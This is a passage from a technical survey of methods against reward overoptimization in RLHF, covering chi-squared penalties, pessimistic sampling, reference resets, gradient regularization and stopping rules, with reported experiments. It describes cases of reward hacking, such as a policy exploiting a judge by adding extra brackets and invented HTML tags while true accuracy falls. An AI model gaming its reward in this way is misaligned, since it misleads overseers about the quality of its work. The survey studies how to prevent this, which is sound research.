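and clips the difference between the two responses' rewards. The new expression comes from penalizing half the chi-squared divergence plus the KL divergence. The first part provides the pessimism. The second is there for a technical reason: under a chi-squared penalty alone, the best policy may give some responses zero probability, and one can't then recover their rewards from the policy. Huang and colleagues show that the weight on the KL part can be any positive number up to 1 without affecting the guarantee.

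Suppose β = 0.1 and the data imply that one response's reward is 1 higher than another's. To represent that gap while the worse response keeps its reference probability, DPO has to make the better one 22,000 times as likely as it is under the reference policy, and χPO only 8.8 times. If rewards range from 0 to R, χPO's optimal policy makes a response at most 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference policy does, compared with e^(R/β) times under the KL penalty.

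In the example with responses A and B, the χPO optimum at β = 0.1 gives the overrated response 3% of the time and the decent one 93%, for a true expected reward of 0.47. The KL policy also improves with a larger β. At its best, with β near 0.22, it gives the decent response 83% of the time, for a true expected reward of 0.42. The example alone therefore doesn't show that a KL penalty must fail. Huang and colleagues' full proof adds a second prompt on which the good response leads by only a small margin. A β large enough to be safe on the first prompt is too large to exploit that margin on the second. Even with the best β, the KL policy's shortfall shrinks no faster than 1/log n, while χPO's shrinks as 1/√n.

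Their main theorem states that, with high probability and a suitable β, χPO falls short of any given policy π* by at most about

V · e^(2R) · √(W(π*) · log|Π| / n)

where |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent and V bounds the differences between the rewards they imply. The best β depends on W(π*), which nobody knows in advance. A β chosen without that knowledge still gives a guarantee, but W(π*) then comes out of the square root.

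They tested χPO on the Reddit summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to judge the summaries against a baseline.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerates long training and a small β far better. But a given β means a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, since χPO adds the chi-squared term to the KL term, so comparing rows at equal β flatters it. Between the best settings of each method the difference is 0.7 points, well within the noise. The experiment is good evidence that χPO is harder to misconfigure. It is not evidence that χPO reaches a higher peak.

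### Imitating the preferred responses

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives pessimism from an imaginary adversary. For each policy, the adversary picks a reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well but makes the policy look poor relative to some baseline policy. The learner chooses the policy that compares best with the baseline under the reward function the adversary picked for it.

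This max-min problem is hard to solve as stated. If the maximization and minimization can be swapped, it becomes a search over reward functions with an added term that penalizes optimism. This term is the highest KL-penalized value that any policy could reach under r, minus the baseline's average reward. By the formulas for π* in the last section, it equals the average of −β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over baseline responses y, so it falls as π* makes those responses more likely. In terms of the policy, the objective is the DPO loss plus a multiple of −log π(y | x), the ordinary supervised loss on baseline responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the method regularized preference optimization (RPO).

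The paper's smallest example has three responses, a, b and c, and one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is at its lowest whenever b has probability zero and a does not, so a policy that gives a and c half the time each minimizes the loss, even if c is terrible. The supervised term breaks the tie between such policies by moving all the probability to a.

Swapping the players requires a convexity condition, which holds, for instance, if the average of any two admissible reward functions is also admissible. Linear rewards satisfy this condition, but Huang and colleagues call it unrealistic for language models and prove that RPO can fail without it. In their example, neither the data nor the supervised term distinguishes the reward function that favors A from the one that favors B, so RPO may return the policy for the wrong one. If the average of the two were admissible, it would score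 both rare responses at 0.5, have a lower loss, and lead to a policy that mostly gives the decent response. A large network can represent many averages, so its behavior may be closer to the convex case than a two-function example suggests, but neither paper settles this.

Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred RPO in 56% of 150 test cases for one model and 54% for the other, about 1.5 and 1 standard errors above an even split. On MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn chat graded out of 10, RPO scored 0.1 and 0.2 points higher. The log-probability of the preferred responses also fell less during training with RPO, which Liu and colleagues regard as a sign of reduced overoptimization. This is weak evidence, because RPO's supervised term raises that log-probability.

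### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

The results so far concern errors from limited data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) allows for a proxy that is wrong for any reason, including a hand-written reward. It requires only that the proxy have some positive correlation κ with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, such as π₀. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This is a stricter standard than overoptimization, since a policy that has lost half of its peak gain is overoptimized but has not yet hacked the reward.

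Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy. The proxy is then κ times the true reward plus √(1 − κ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. A change of policy can raise the average remainder by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence, so

gain in true reward ≥ (1/κ) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − κ²) · χ²)]

If the bracket is positive, the true reward must have improved. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximize the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ², and they use a smaller multiple when the correlation is stronger.

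The guarantee covers only small KL divergences. If proxy scores are normally distributed and the policy is the KL optimum, raising the mean score by s standard deviations gives a KL divergence of s²/2 and a chi-squared divergence of e^(s²) − 1. The bracket then turns negative at about 0.9 nats for a correlation of 0.8, and at about 2.8 nats even for a correlation of 0.99. By comparison, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 to 10 nats. The true reward may well keep improving beyond these points, but correlation alone doesn't guarantee it.

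For tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues also base the penalty on the two policies' occupancy measures, the (discounted) frequencies with which each policy visits situations and takes actions in them. The usual penalty instead compares the policies' choices in each situation. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy reward overweights the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost identical to the base policy choice by choice, but the small differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. The two occupancy measures are then very different. Since nobody can compute these frequencies exactly, the method trains a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and derives the penalty from its output.

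They tested both changes in five environments, choosing the best penalty strength for each method by true reward. In the diabetes simulation (scores in thousands), the base policy scored −72.6 and training without a penalty scored −599. Penalties on choices did no better than the base policy, scoring −73.4 with KL and −74.8 with chi-squared. Penalties on occupancy scored −48.9 with KL and −47.6 with chi-squared, not far from the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. So nearly all of the improvement came from comparing occupancy rather than from replacing KL with chi-squared. In a pandemic simulation, the best KL version did slightly better than the best chi-squared one, though chi-squared was clearly ahead in a small gridworld.

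When a language model answers a single prompt, the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, so the penalties differ only in their choice of divergence. In that setting, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 without a penalty. Chi-squared's advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the spread of 0.27 between KL runs, although the chi-squared runs were more consistent. Occupancy penalties should matter more for agents that take many actions, where Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two comparisons to differ.

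### Staying where the reward model has data

All these penalties measure distance from π₀, which is a good proxy for coverage only if the compared responses came from π₀. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead models the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training data. During reinforcement learning, the method assigns a low value to tokens that this distribution doesn't support and leaves the values of supported tokens unchanged. The policy can therefore move any distance from π₀ within the region that the data cover. The paper proves that the policy improves steadily towards the best one in that region.

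The weakness is that support is binary, so it doesn't measure how well the data cover a response. If each token of a 100-token response has a probability of 0.1 in the data, every token is well supported, but the whole response has a probability of only 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A reward model may misjudge such an unusual combination of ordinary tokens.

### Pessimism at inference

Best-of-n sampling has the same problem as a policy trained with too little caution. The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ derived earlier gives it a coverage coefficient of n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. Drawing more samples improves the chance of finding a good response, but the possible error grows as √(n/2) · ε.

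Consider a reward model that scores every response correctly except one, which has a probability of 0.001, a true value of 0 and the top score of 1. The other responses have values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9. The expected true reward of best-of-n peaks at 0.85, when n is about 31. At n = 1,000, best-of-n returns the bad response 63% of the time, and the expected true reward falls to 0.33.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a sampler that avoids the decline. It also draws n responses and scores them, but then gives each one the weight

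max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β)

with λ set so that the weights average 1, and uses rejection sampling to return a response with probability proportional to its weight. This is the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, no response can become much more than 1/β times as likely as under π₀, however large n is. Extra samples only make the approximation more accurate.

In the example, the sampler with β = 0.01 returns the bad response about 2% of the time and earns 0.84 for any large n. That is no better than best-of-n with n = 31, but it doesn't require the developer to find the right n. The developer must still choose β, and overoptimization returns if β is too small.

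### The assumptions against practice

Taken literally, the guarantees are almost uninformative for a real language model. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log|Π| of up to 11 billion, so with 100,000 comparisons the square root in the χPO bound exceeds 300 even when coverage is perfect. The factor e^(2R) loosens the bound further. If the best response beats the worst 95% of the time, R is about 3 and the factor is about 400. Huang and colleagues regard this factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model, and Liu and colleagues' bound has a similar one. The bounds can still show how the error depends on coverage, which is the reason to prefer one penalty to another.

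Coverage is a problem for long responses because the coefficients for each token multiply. If each token contributes a factor of 1.1, a 100-token response has a coefficient of about 14,000. Liu and colleagues use a less strict definition, which compares each candidate reward function's error under the policy with its error on the data. If rewards depend on a few general features, this coefficient can be modest even for text that nobody has compared. It is harder to say whether the coefficient is also modest for the strange text that optimization finds.

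The theory also assumes realizability, meaning that the model can represent the true reward (for Zhu and colleagues and for Liu and colleagues) or the optimal regularized policy (for Huang and colleagues). With enough comparisons, ε then goes to zero. If labelers reward confident nonsense, or the network can't represent what they care about, more data won't remove the error, and pessimism only limits how much the policy magnifies it. The results also depend on the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve single-policy concentrability when preferences can be circular, so that people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a.

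Too much caution can also make a policy worse. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* fine-tuned a reward model to be pessimistic, then trained policies against it with and without a KL penalty. The policy trained without the penalty did better, apparently because the penalty ruled out good policies that were far from the reference but that the reward model could score safely.

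## Resetting the reference policy and preferring flat optima

The KL penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy constrains the trained policy more as training continues. At the KL-regularized optimum π*, the penalty exactly cancels the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so further training doesn't change the policy. Making the current policy the new reference resets the penalty to zero, and the differences in reward again have their full effect on training.

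In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) saw this braking when they trained Google's Gemma 7B against a reward model. With the supervised model as a fixed reference, the reward leveled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. With no penalty, the reward rose very fast, but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps.

Long training runs on problems with checkable answers have the same difficulty. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), such training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence dominates the objective. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) therefore periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes resetting after scores on programming problems suddenly dropped in one run, and after progress stopped and the divergence spiked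 in others. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 3,000 steps with periodic resets.

The resets in those runs were meant to keep the policy learning, not to prevent overoptimization. With a flawed reward model, one might expect resets to make overoptimization worse, since they remove any fixed limit on how far the policy can move from its starting point.

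### Rules for moving the reference

Let θ be the policy's weights, θ_ref those of the reference and θ₀ those at the start of training.

| Method | Update | When |
|---|---|---|
| Reference reset | θ_ref ← θ, and clear the optimizer's state | when progress stalls |
| Trust-region DPO, hard | θ_ref ← θ | every τ steps |
| Trust-region DPO, soft | θ_ref ← αθ + (1 − α)θ_ref | every step |
| WARP | θ_ref ← μθ + (1 − μ)θ_ref | every step |
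| Elastic Reset | θ̄ ← (1 − η)θ + ηθ̄ | every step |
| | θ ← θ̄, then θ̄ ← θ₀ | every n steps |

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) devised trust-region DPO in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*. Ordinary DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so probability shifts to responses outside the data. They suggest this is hard to reverse because the curvature of the DPO loss shrinks as m grows, where m is the gap between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses. One factor in the curvature, σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), is 0.25 at m = 0 but only 0.0066 at m = 5. Resetting the reference policy to the current policy returns m to zero and restores the curvature.

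Trust-region DPO and WARP use the same form of soft rule, but their settings make it behave very differently. If the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by (1 − α)/α steps. The lag is 99 steps at WARP's usual μ of 0.01, but less than one step at α = 0.6, which Gorbatovski and colleagues found to work well. When the lag is this short, m stays near zero, and the loss keeps pushing the two responses apart while the reference barely restrains it.

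Hard updates every 32 steps raised DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4, from 18.2% to 27.7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. A version already trained to follow instructions gained less, rising from 40.3% to 42.8%. In a separate dialogue test, ordinary DPO and trust-region DPO had similar quality near the original reference policy. Further from it, trust-region DPO reached a higher peak and declined later.

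*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that moves the policy back instead of moving the reference forward. Every n steps, Elastic Reset returns the policy to a running average of its own weights and restarts the average from θ₀. One of their tests measures drift unusually directly. A French-to-English translator feeds an English-to-German one, and training rewards only the final German, so the intermediate English can degrade. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation.

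| | German (the task) | English (drift) |
|---|---|---|
| English translator frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Noukhovitch and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions. PPO with a KL penalty cut its score on a programming benchmark from 11.0% to 7.8%, while Elastic Reset kept it at 11.0% and gained slightly more reward. They had no gold reward model, so this is evidence more about preserving abilities than about overoptimization. They also warn that the method is sensitive to how often the model is reset.

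It isn't clear why restarting the average should matter. Under the stated rule, the weight of θ₀ in the average after n steps is ηⁿ. In the translation runs, η was 0.99 and n was 23,000, so θ₀ would have almost no weight, and the policy would return only to an average over roughly its last hundred steps. Yet in an experiment on film reviews with similar settings, leaving out the restart worsened the trade-off between reward and drift at high rewards.

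### Averaging several policies

WARP combines its moving reference with two further kinds of averaging. It trains two or more policies from the same starting weights θ_init, each with the prompts in a different order, and merges them. With δ₁ and δ₂ for the two changes in weights and Ω for the angle between them, an equal merge is

θ_merged = θ_init + (sin(Ω/2)/sin Ω) · (δ₁ + δ₂)

The changes turn out to be nearly perpendicular, so each gets a coefficient of about 0.71. A plain average would give each 0.5 and leave a combined change about 30% shorter than either original. WARP then moves most of the way back to the start,

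θ_init ← (1 − η)θ_init + η · θ_merged, usually with η = 0.3

and repeats the whole procedure from there. Moving back costs proportionally less reward than it saves in KL divergence.

Raters' preferences are rough evidence that merging and repetition added more than the moving reference did. On a scale where 0.5 means "slightly better", Gemma with only the moving reference scored 0.07 against the larger model Mixtral, about the same as Google's release of Gemma at 0.08. One round of WARP scored 0.13, three rounds 0.18 and five rounds 0.17. Ramé and colleagues trained against the largest reward model they had, so they had none left to serve as the gold reward. They acknowledge that policies can exploit the reward model when they move far from the starting point.

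Chegini et al. (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, apply averaging to the reference policy. They report that this allows a larger KL divergence without loss of stability and achieves higher rewards than PPO.

### Why not just lower β?

Suppose that training reaches the KL optimum in each round and that the reference then moves there. The first round gives π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β). The second multiplies by the same factor again, and after i rounds

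πᵢ ∝ π₀ · exp(i · r/β) = π₀ · exp(r/(β/i))

This is also the optimum of a single run with the original reference and a penalty of β/i. If only this algebra mattered, resets would be a roundabout way to weaken the penalty.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this on the Reddit summarization task in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An 8-billion-parameter reward model provided both the preference labels and the gold reward. They tuned β separately for GRPO with a fixed reference and for GRPO with the reference reset every 200 steps. The win rates are against reference summaries, with the gold model as judge.

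| Policy | Supervised model | DPO | Trust-region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO a great deal in three cases but did not help with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They made little difference to DPO, which casts some doubt on how widely the gains reported by Gorbatovski and colleagues apply.

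For Pythia 1B, no fixed β worked as well as resetting the reference policy. Lowering β to β/i in round i while keeping the reference fixed worked better than a constant β, but not as well as resetting. Much as the algebra predicts, a run with resets and β = 0.3 had about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps as a run with a fixed reference and β = 0.06. But the run with resets had a considerably higher gold reward.

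One possible reason is that the group added the KL penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Tang and Munos showed that this generally gives the wrong gradient, so the equivalence between resets and a smaller β may not hold for the penalty used in these runs.

Training can also end somewhere other than the optimum. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a faulty check that accepted one wrong answer to each. At the KL optimum, responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, so the wrong answers' share of accepted answers should have stayed at 12.8% for any β. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, training cut the share to 2.5%, because the problems share weights and rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others too. When the check accepted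 the same wrong answer for all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% but varied widely between runs. Two training procedures with the same optimum can therefore exploit a reward's errors to different degrees.

### From flat optima to an accurate reward model

Ackermann and colleagues think that resets work because long rounds let the policy settle in flat regions, where small changes to its weights barely alter its reward. In a run with Pythia 1B, the norm (length) of the gradient spiked at the start of each round and fell only after the reward had leveled off. As the norm fell, the reward became less sensitive to random changes in the weights, and the reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on the policy's responses also fell. The reward model was therefore more accurate on the current policy's responses by the time the next round began. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward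 and KL divergence but took more computation.

Their theoretical argument for why flatness and accuracy go together has three steps.

1. Penalizing the gradient norm steers training towards flat maxima, as work on supervised learning had already established.
2. If the reward is flat in the policy's weights, it is also fairly flat around the policy's typical response. Pairs of similar responses with very different scores are then rare.
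3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses, any such pair is one the reward model has misjudged.

The last step has a formula. Suppose that the true rewards of two responses within a distance δ of each other differ by at most Lδ, and let P be the chance that two of the policy's responses are that close but have proxy scores more than K apart, with K greater than Lδ. Then

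excess Bradley-Terry loss ≥ 2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P

where the excess is measured against the loss of the true reward. With Lδ = 0.5, K = 3 and P = 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. This is a lower bound, so it shows that sharp peaks imply errors, but not that a flat region is free of them.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

A developer can also seek flat regions without resets. Let ℒ be minus the expected proxy reward. Gradient regularization minimizes

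ℒ + (γ/2) · ‖∇ℒ‖²

Differentiating the second term exactly would require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues approximate it with a finite difference. They compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights θ, then a second gradient g₂ at θ + εg₁, a point where the loss is slightly higher, and follow

g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε

In the mathematics runs, γ and ε were both 0.001, which reduces the formula to g₂. Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the method adds little time. An update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

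They compared this method with a KL penalty on two tasks. On AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied both the preference labels and the final verdicts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model was the judge during training. It saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. The AlpacaFarm columns give win rates, and the GSM8K columns give true accuracy. All the policies are Qwen 2.5 models.

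| | AlpacaFarm 0.5B | AlpacaFarm 1.5B | AlpacaFarm 3B | GSM8K 0.5B | GSM8K 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% | – | – |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

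Without regularization, the smaller GSM8K policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell.

The AlpacaFarm margins are modest except at 3 billion parameters. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the group ran the whole pipeline three times, training a new reward model each time. Gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points in every run, but the KL penalty's win rate varied from 25.1% to 38.5% across runs. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets did best, at 42.4% against 40.2% for gradient regularization. The GSM8K margins are much larger, but the group did not tune the KL penalty's β there, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap. Gradient regularization looks weaker on summarization, where its best win rate in a single-seed test with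 Pythia 1B was 58.4%, compared with 62.2% for a tuned KL penalty and 78.1% for resets.

### The gradient norm as a warning sign

In the unregularized GSM8K run with the smaller policy, the gradient norm began to rise as true accuracy started to fall. Developers can track the norm without gold labels, so it could help warn of overoptimization. However, it also jumps at the start of every round after a reset, when nothing has gone wrong. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, propose a related signal. In their mathematics experiments, the main directions of the weight updates changed much more in runs that exploited the reward than in clean ones. Confining the gradients to directions taken from a clean run delayed the exploitation.

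The theory behind gradient regularization fits language models only loosely. It assumes that a response is a point in a continuous space, drawn from a normal distribution around the policy's average response, but text is discrete and has no obvious measure of distance. It also assumes that similar responses have similar true rewards, but in mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so a large difference in score between similar responses may be correct.

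The method also does not exclude optima that are flat but wrong. Ackermann and colleagues did not see any in their experiments, but they warn that if such optima exist, gradient regularization could cause reward hacking and the gradient norm would be misleading. For instance, a reward model that consistently gives longer answers higher scores could raise the scores of many similar responses together, leaving no sharp peak to avoid.

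## Deciding how far to optimize

Anyone who optimizes against a reward model has to choose how far to go by setting the number of training steps, a KL budget or the value of n in best-of-n. Setting a KL penalty makes this choice indirectly, since the penalty acts much like early stopping. A small error in the choice loses little of the possible gain. Let x be the policy's distance d from the reference, divided by the distance at which gold reward peaks. Under the laws that Gao and colleagues fitted, the policy keeps a share x(2 − x) of the peak gain with best-of-n and x(1 − log x) with reinforcement learning. These shares are 75% and 85% at half the peak distance, but 0% and 61% at twice the peak distance. A developer who is unsure where the peak lies should therefore stop early rather than late.

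### Why a KL budget doesn't transfer between methods

Reinforcement learning moves much further from π₀ in KL divergence than best-of-n does, because each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced, while best-of-n always samples from π₀. Doubling n adds at most 0.69 nats. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly as the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples it. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes runs in which the divergence typically stayed below 100 nats. For best-of-n to reach 100 nats, n would have to be about 7 × 10⁴³.

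The proxy score is a better measure for comparing optimization methods, but it is inexact. Early in optimization, reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward.

### How much optimization the data can support

The best stopping point also depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Aouad and colleagues study this with a simple selection problem. There is a large universe of responses, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response is a candidate answer to a given prompt with probability p. The data consist of M comparisons between pairs chosen without regard to the rewards or the prompt. The reference policy's choices are independent of the rewards, so it earns μ on average. A policy with a KL budget of K nats can then gain at most

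gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

however it uses the data.

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality: the average of any quantity f under a policy is at most the policy's KL divergence from the reference plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the reference. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference, R is normal, so the logarithm is t²σ²/2, and

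gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

For the limit from M, note that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which at most 2pM on average are candidates for a new prompt. The data contain no information about the other candidates, which are worth μ on average. So the gain can't exceed the average of Z, the largest value of R − μ among the compared candidates (or zero, if none is positive). The average of e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the candidates' own averages, and so at most (1 + 2pM) · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms gives

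gain ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so the same minimization completes the proof.

The bound is nearly attainable. If the M comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) responses, they give a full ranking, and a policy can choose the top-ranked candidate. When K and the data are large, this policy gains about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the bound because log √M is half of log M. Bradley-Terry noise in the labels doesn't change this limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow like log(pM), since a smaller budget gains less reward than the data allow and a larger one adds nothing.

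Suppose p is 1%. The table shows the budget at which the two limits meet, the n that uses up that budget, and the largest possible gain.

| Comparisons M | KL budget (nats) | n | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.3 | 550 | 3.26σ |
| 100,000 | 7.6 | 5,400 | 3.90σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 54,000 | 4.45σ |

Each tenfold increase in data supports a tenfold increase in n, or 2.3 more nats, but the first raises the ceiling by only 0.64σ and the second by only 0.55σ. Since p is a stylized measure of how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others, a developer can't use the formula to calculate K for a real dataset. The 2.3-nat increase doesn't depend on p, however, provided that pM is large.

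To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold reward. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model, with 300 comparisons per prompt. For each proxy, they found the n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n sampling gave the highest gold reward on 128 new prompts. A curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variance in these peak gains with noise-free labels, and about 95% to 96% with noisy labels. The fits were almost the same when they reweighted responses by exp(r/β) instead of taking the best of n.

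The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as √M or M. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. But log M fit almost as well as √(log M), with an R² of 0.990, because log M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 over this range and its square root is nearly a straight line there. With noise-free labels, √(log M) did fit better for the larger proxies. All these fits are to the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the rule for K only indirectly. The experiment also did not test human preferences or policies trained by reinforcement learning, which may need more nats to reach the same peak.

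The theory also doesn't explain why gold reward falls after the peak, because the bound levels off as K grows but never declines. The proxy in the proof is the average gold reward given the data, so every policy's expected proxy reward equals its expected gold reward, and extra optimization is harmless. Ordinary reward models aren't calibrated in this way, and the bound doesn't show how much gold reward is lost by optimizing them past log(pM).

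### A geometric stopping rule

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a rule for when to stop optimizing in Markov decision processes. The rule requires a limit on how far the proxy and the true reward disagree, but no gold scores during training. A policy's occupancy measure is a vector η with one entry for each action in each state, and its expected reward is the dot product η · R, where R is the vector of rewards for those actions. The possible vectors η form a convex polytope whose corners correspond to deterministic policies.

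An optimizer that climbs the proxy as steeply as possible starts inside this solid and moves straight in the proxy's direction. As long as that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's, true reward rises too. When the path meets a face, it turns to follow the face. If the new direction is more than 90° from the true reward's, true reward starts to fall. Each turn also reduces the proxy reward gained per unit of distance, which a developer can measure.

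Suppose that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, and that the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy. In the worst case the step makes an angle φ + θ with the true reward, which is sure to rise only if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The proxy's gain per unit of distance is ‖R‖ cos φ, where R is the proxy reward projected onto the directions in which η can move. So the rule is to stop as soon as

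(gain in proxy reward) / (distance moved by η) < ‖R‖ · sin θ

Inside the solid, the ratio equals ‖R‖. With θ = 30°, optimization therefore stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below half its initial value. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality reversed.) If the gain per unit of distance only decreases, no other stopping point on the path has a higher worst-case true reward.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small gridworlds and in random and tree-shaped environments. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their 30,400 cases, and the rule prevented every fall. It also lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it stops optimization as soon as any reward function within the angle θ might decline. Because about four in five cases had no fall to prevent, the rule makes sense mainly where a decline would be unacceptable, as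 the researchers acknowledge.

This method would be hard to apply to a language model. If each whole response to a prompt counts as one action, cos θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward over all possible responses, weighted equally. Nearly all of these responses are gibberish, so a reward model's accuracy on ordinary text is little help in estimating θ. If the chosen θ is too small, the guarantee does not hold.

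### Tuning n on a calibration sample

For best-of-n, a single batch of gold scores is enough to estimate the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call their method HedgeTune. The gold scores can come from a judge that is too expensive for routine use. HedgeTune replaces each proxy score with its percentile u among π₀'s responses and uses the batch to estimate g(u), the average gold reward at that percentile. Since the winner of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, the expected gold reward is the integral of g(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

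∫ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

which HedgeTune solves numerically, rounding n to a whole number.

In the paper's toy example, g(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so quality rises until the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero. The expected gold reward is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). If the best response has a gold reward of 1, a single draw averages 0.19. This average peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13, and falls to 0.27 by n = 100.

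The curve can have both a peak and a trough even when the gold reward is bounded, which contradicts a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues that it has at most one peak or trough. For example, if the gold reward is 1 between the 80th and 98th percentiles of the proxy reward and above the 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere, best-of-n earns 0.18 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 10, 0.04 at n = 200 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. The theorem's proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n. The curve has a single peak if g rises to one peak and then falls. Otherwise the equation may have several solutions, and it is safer to compute the whole curve from the same batch.

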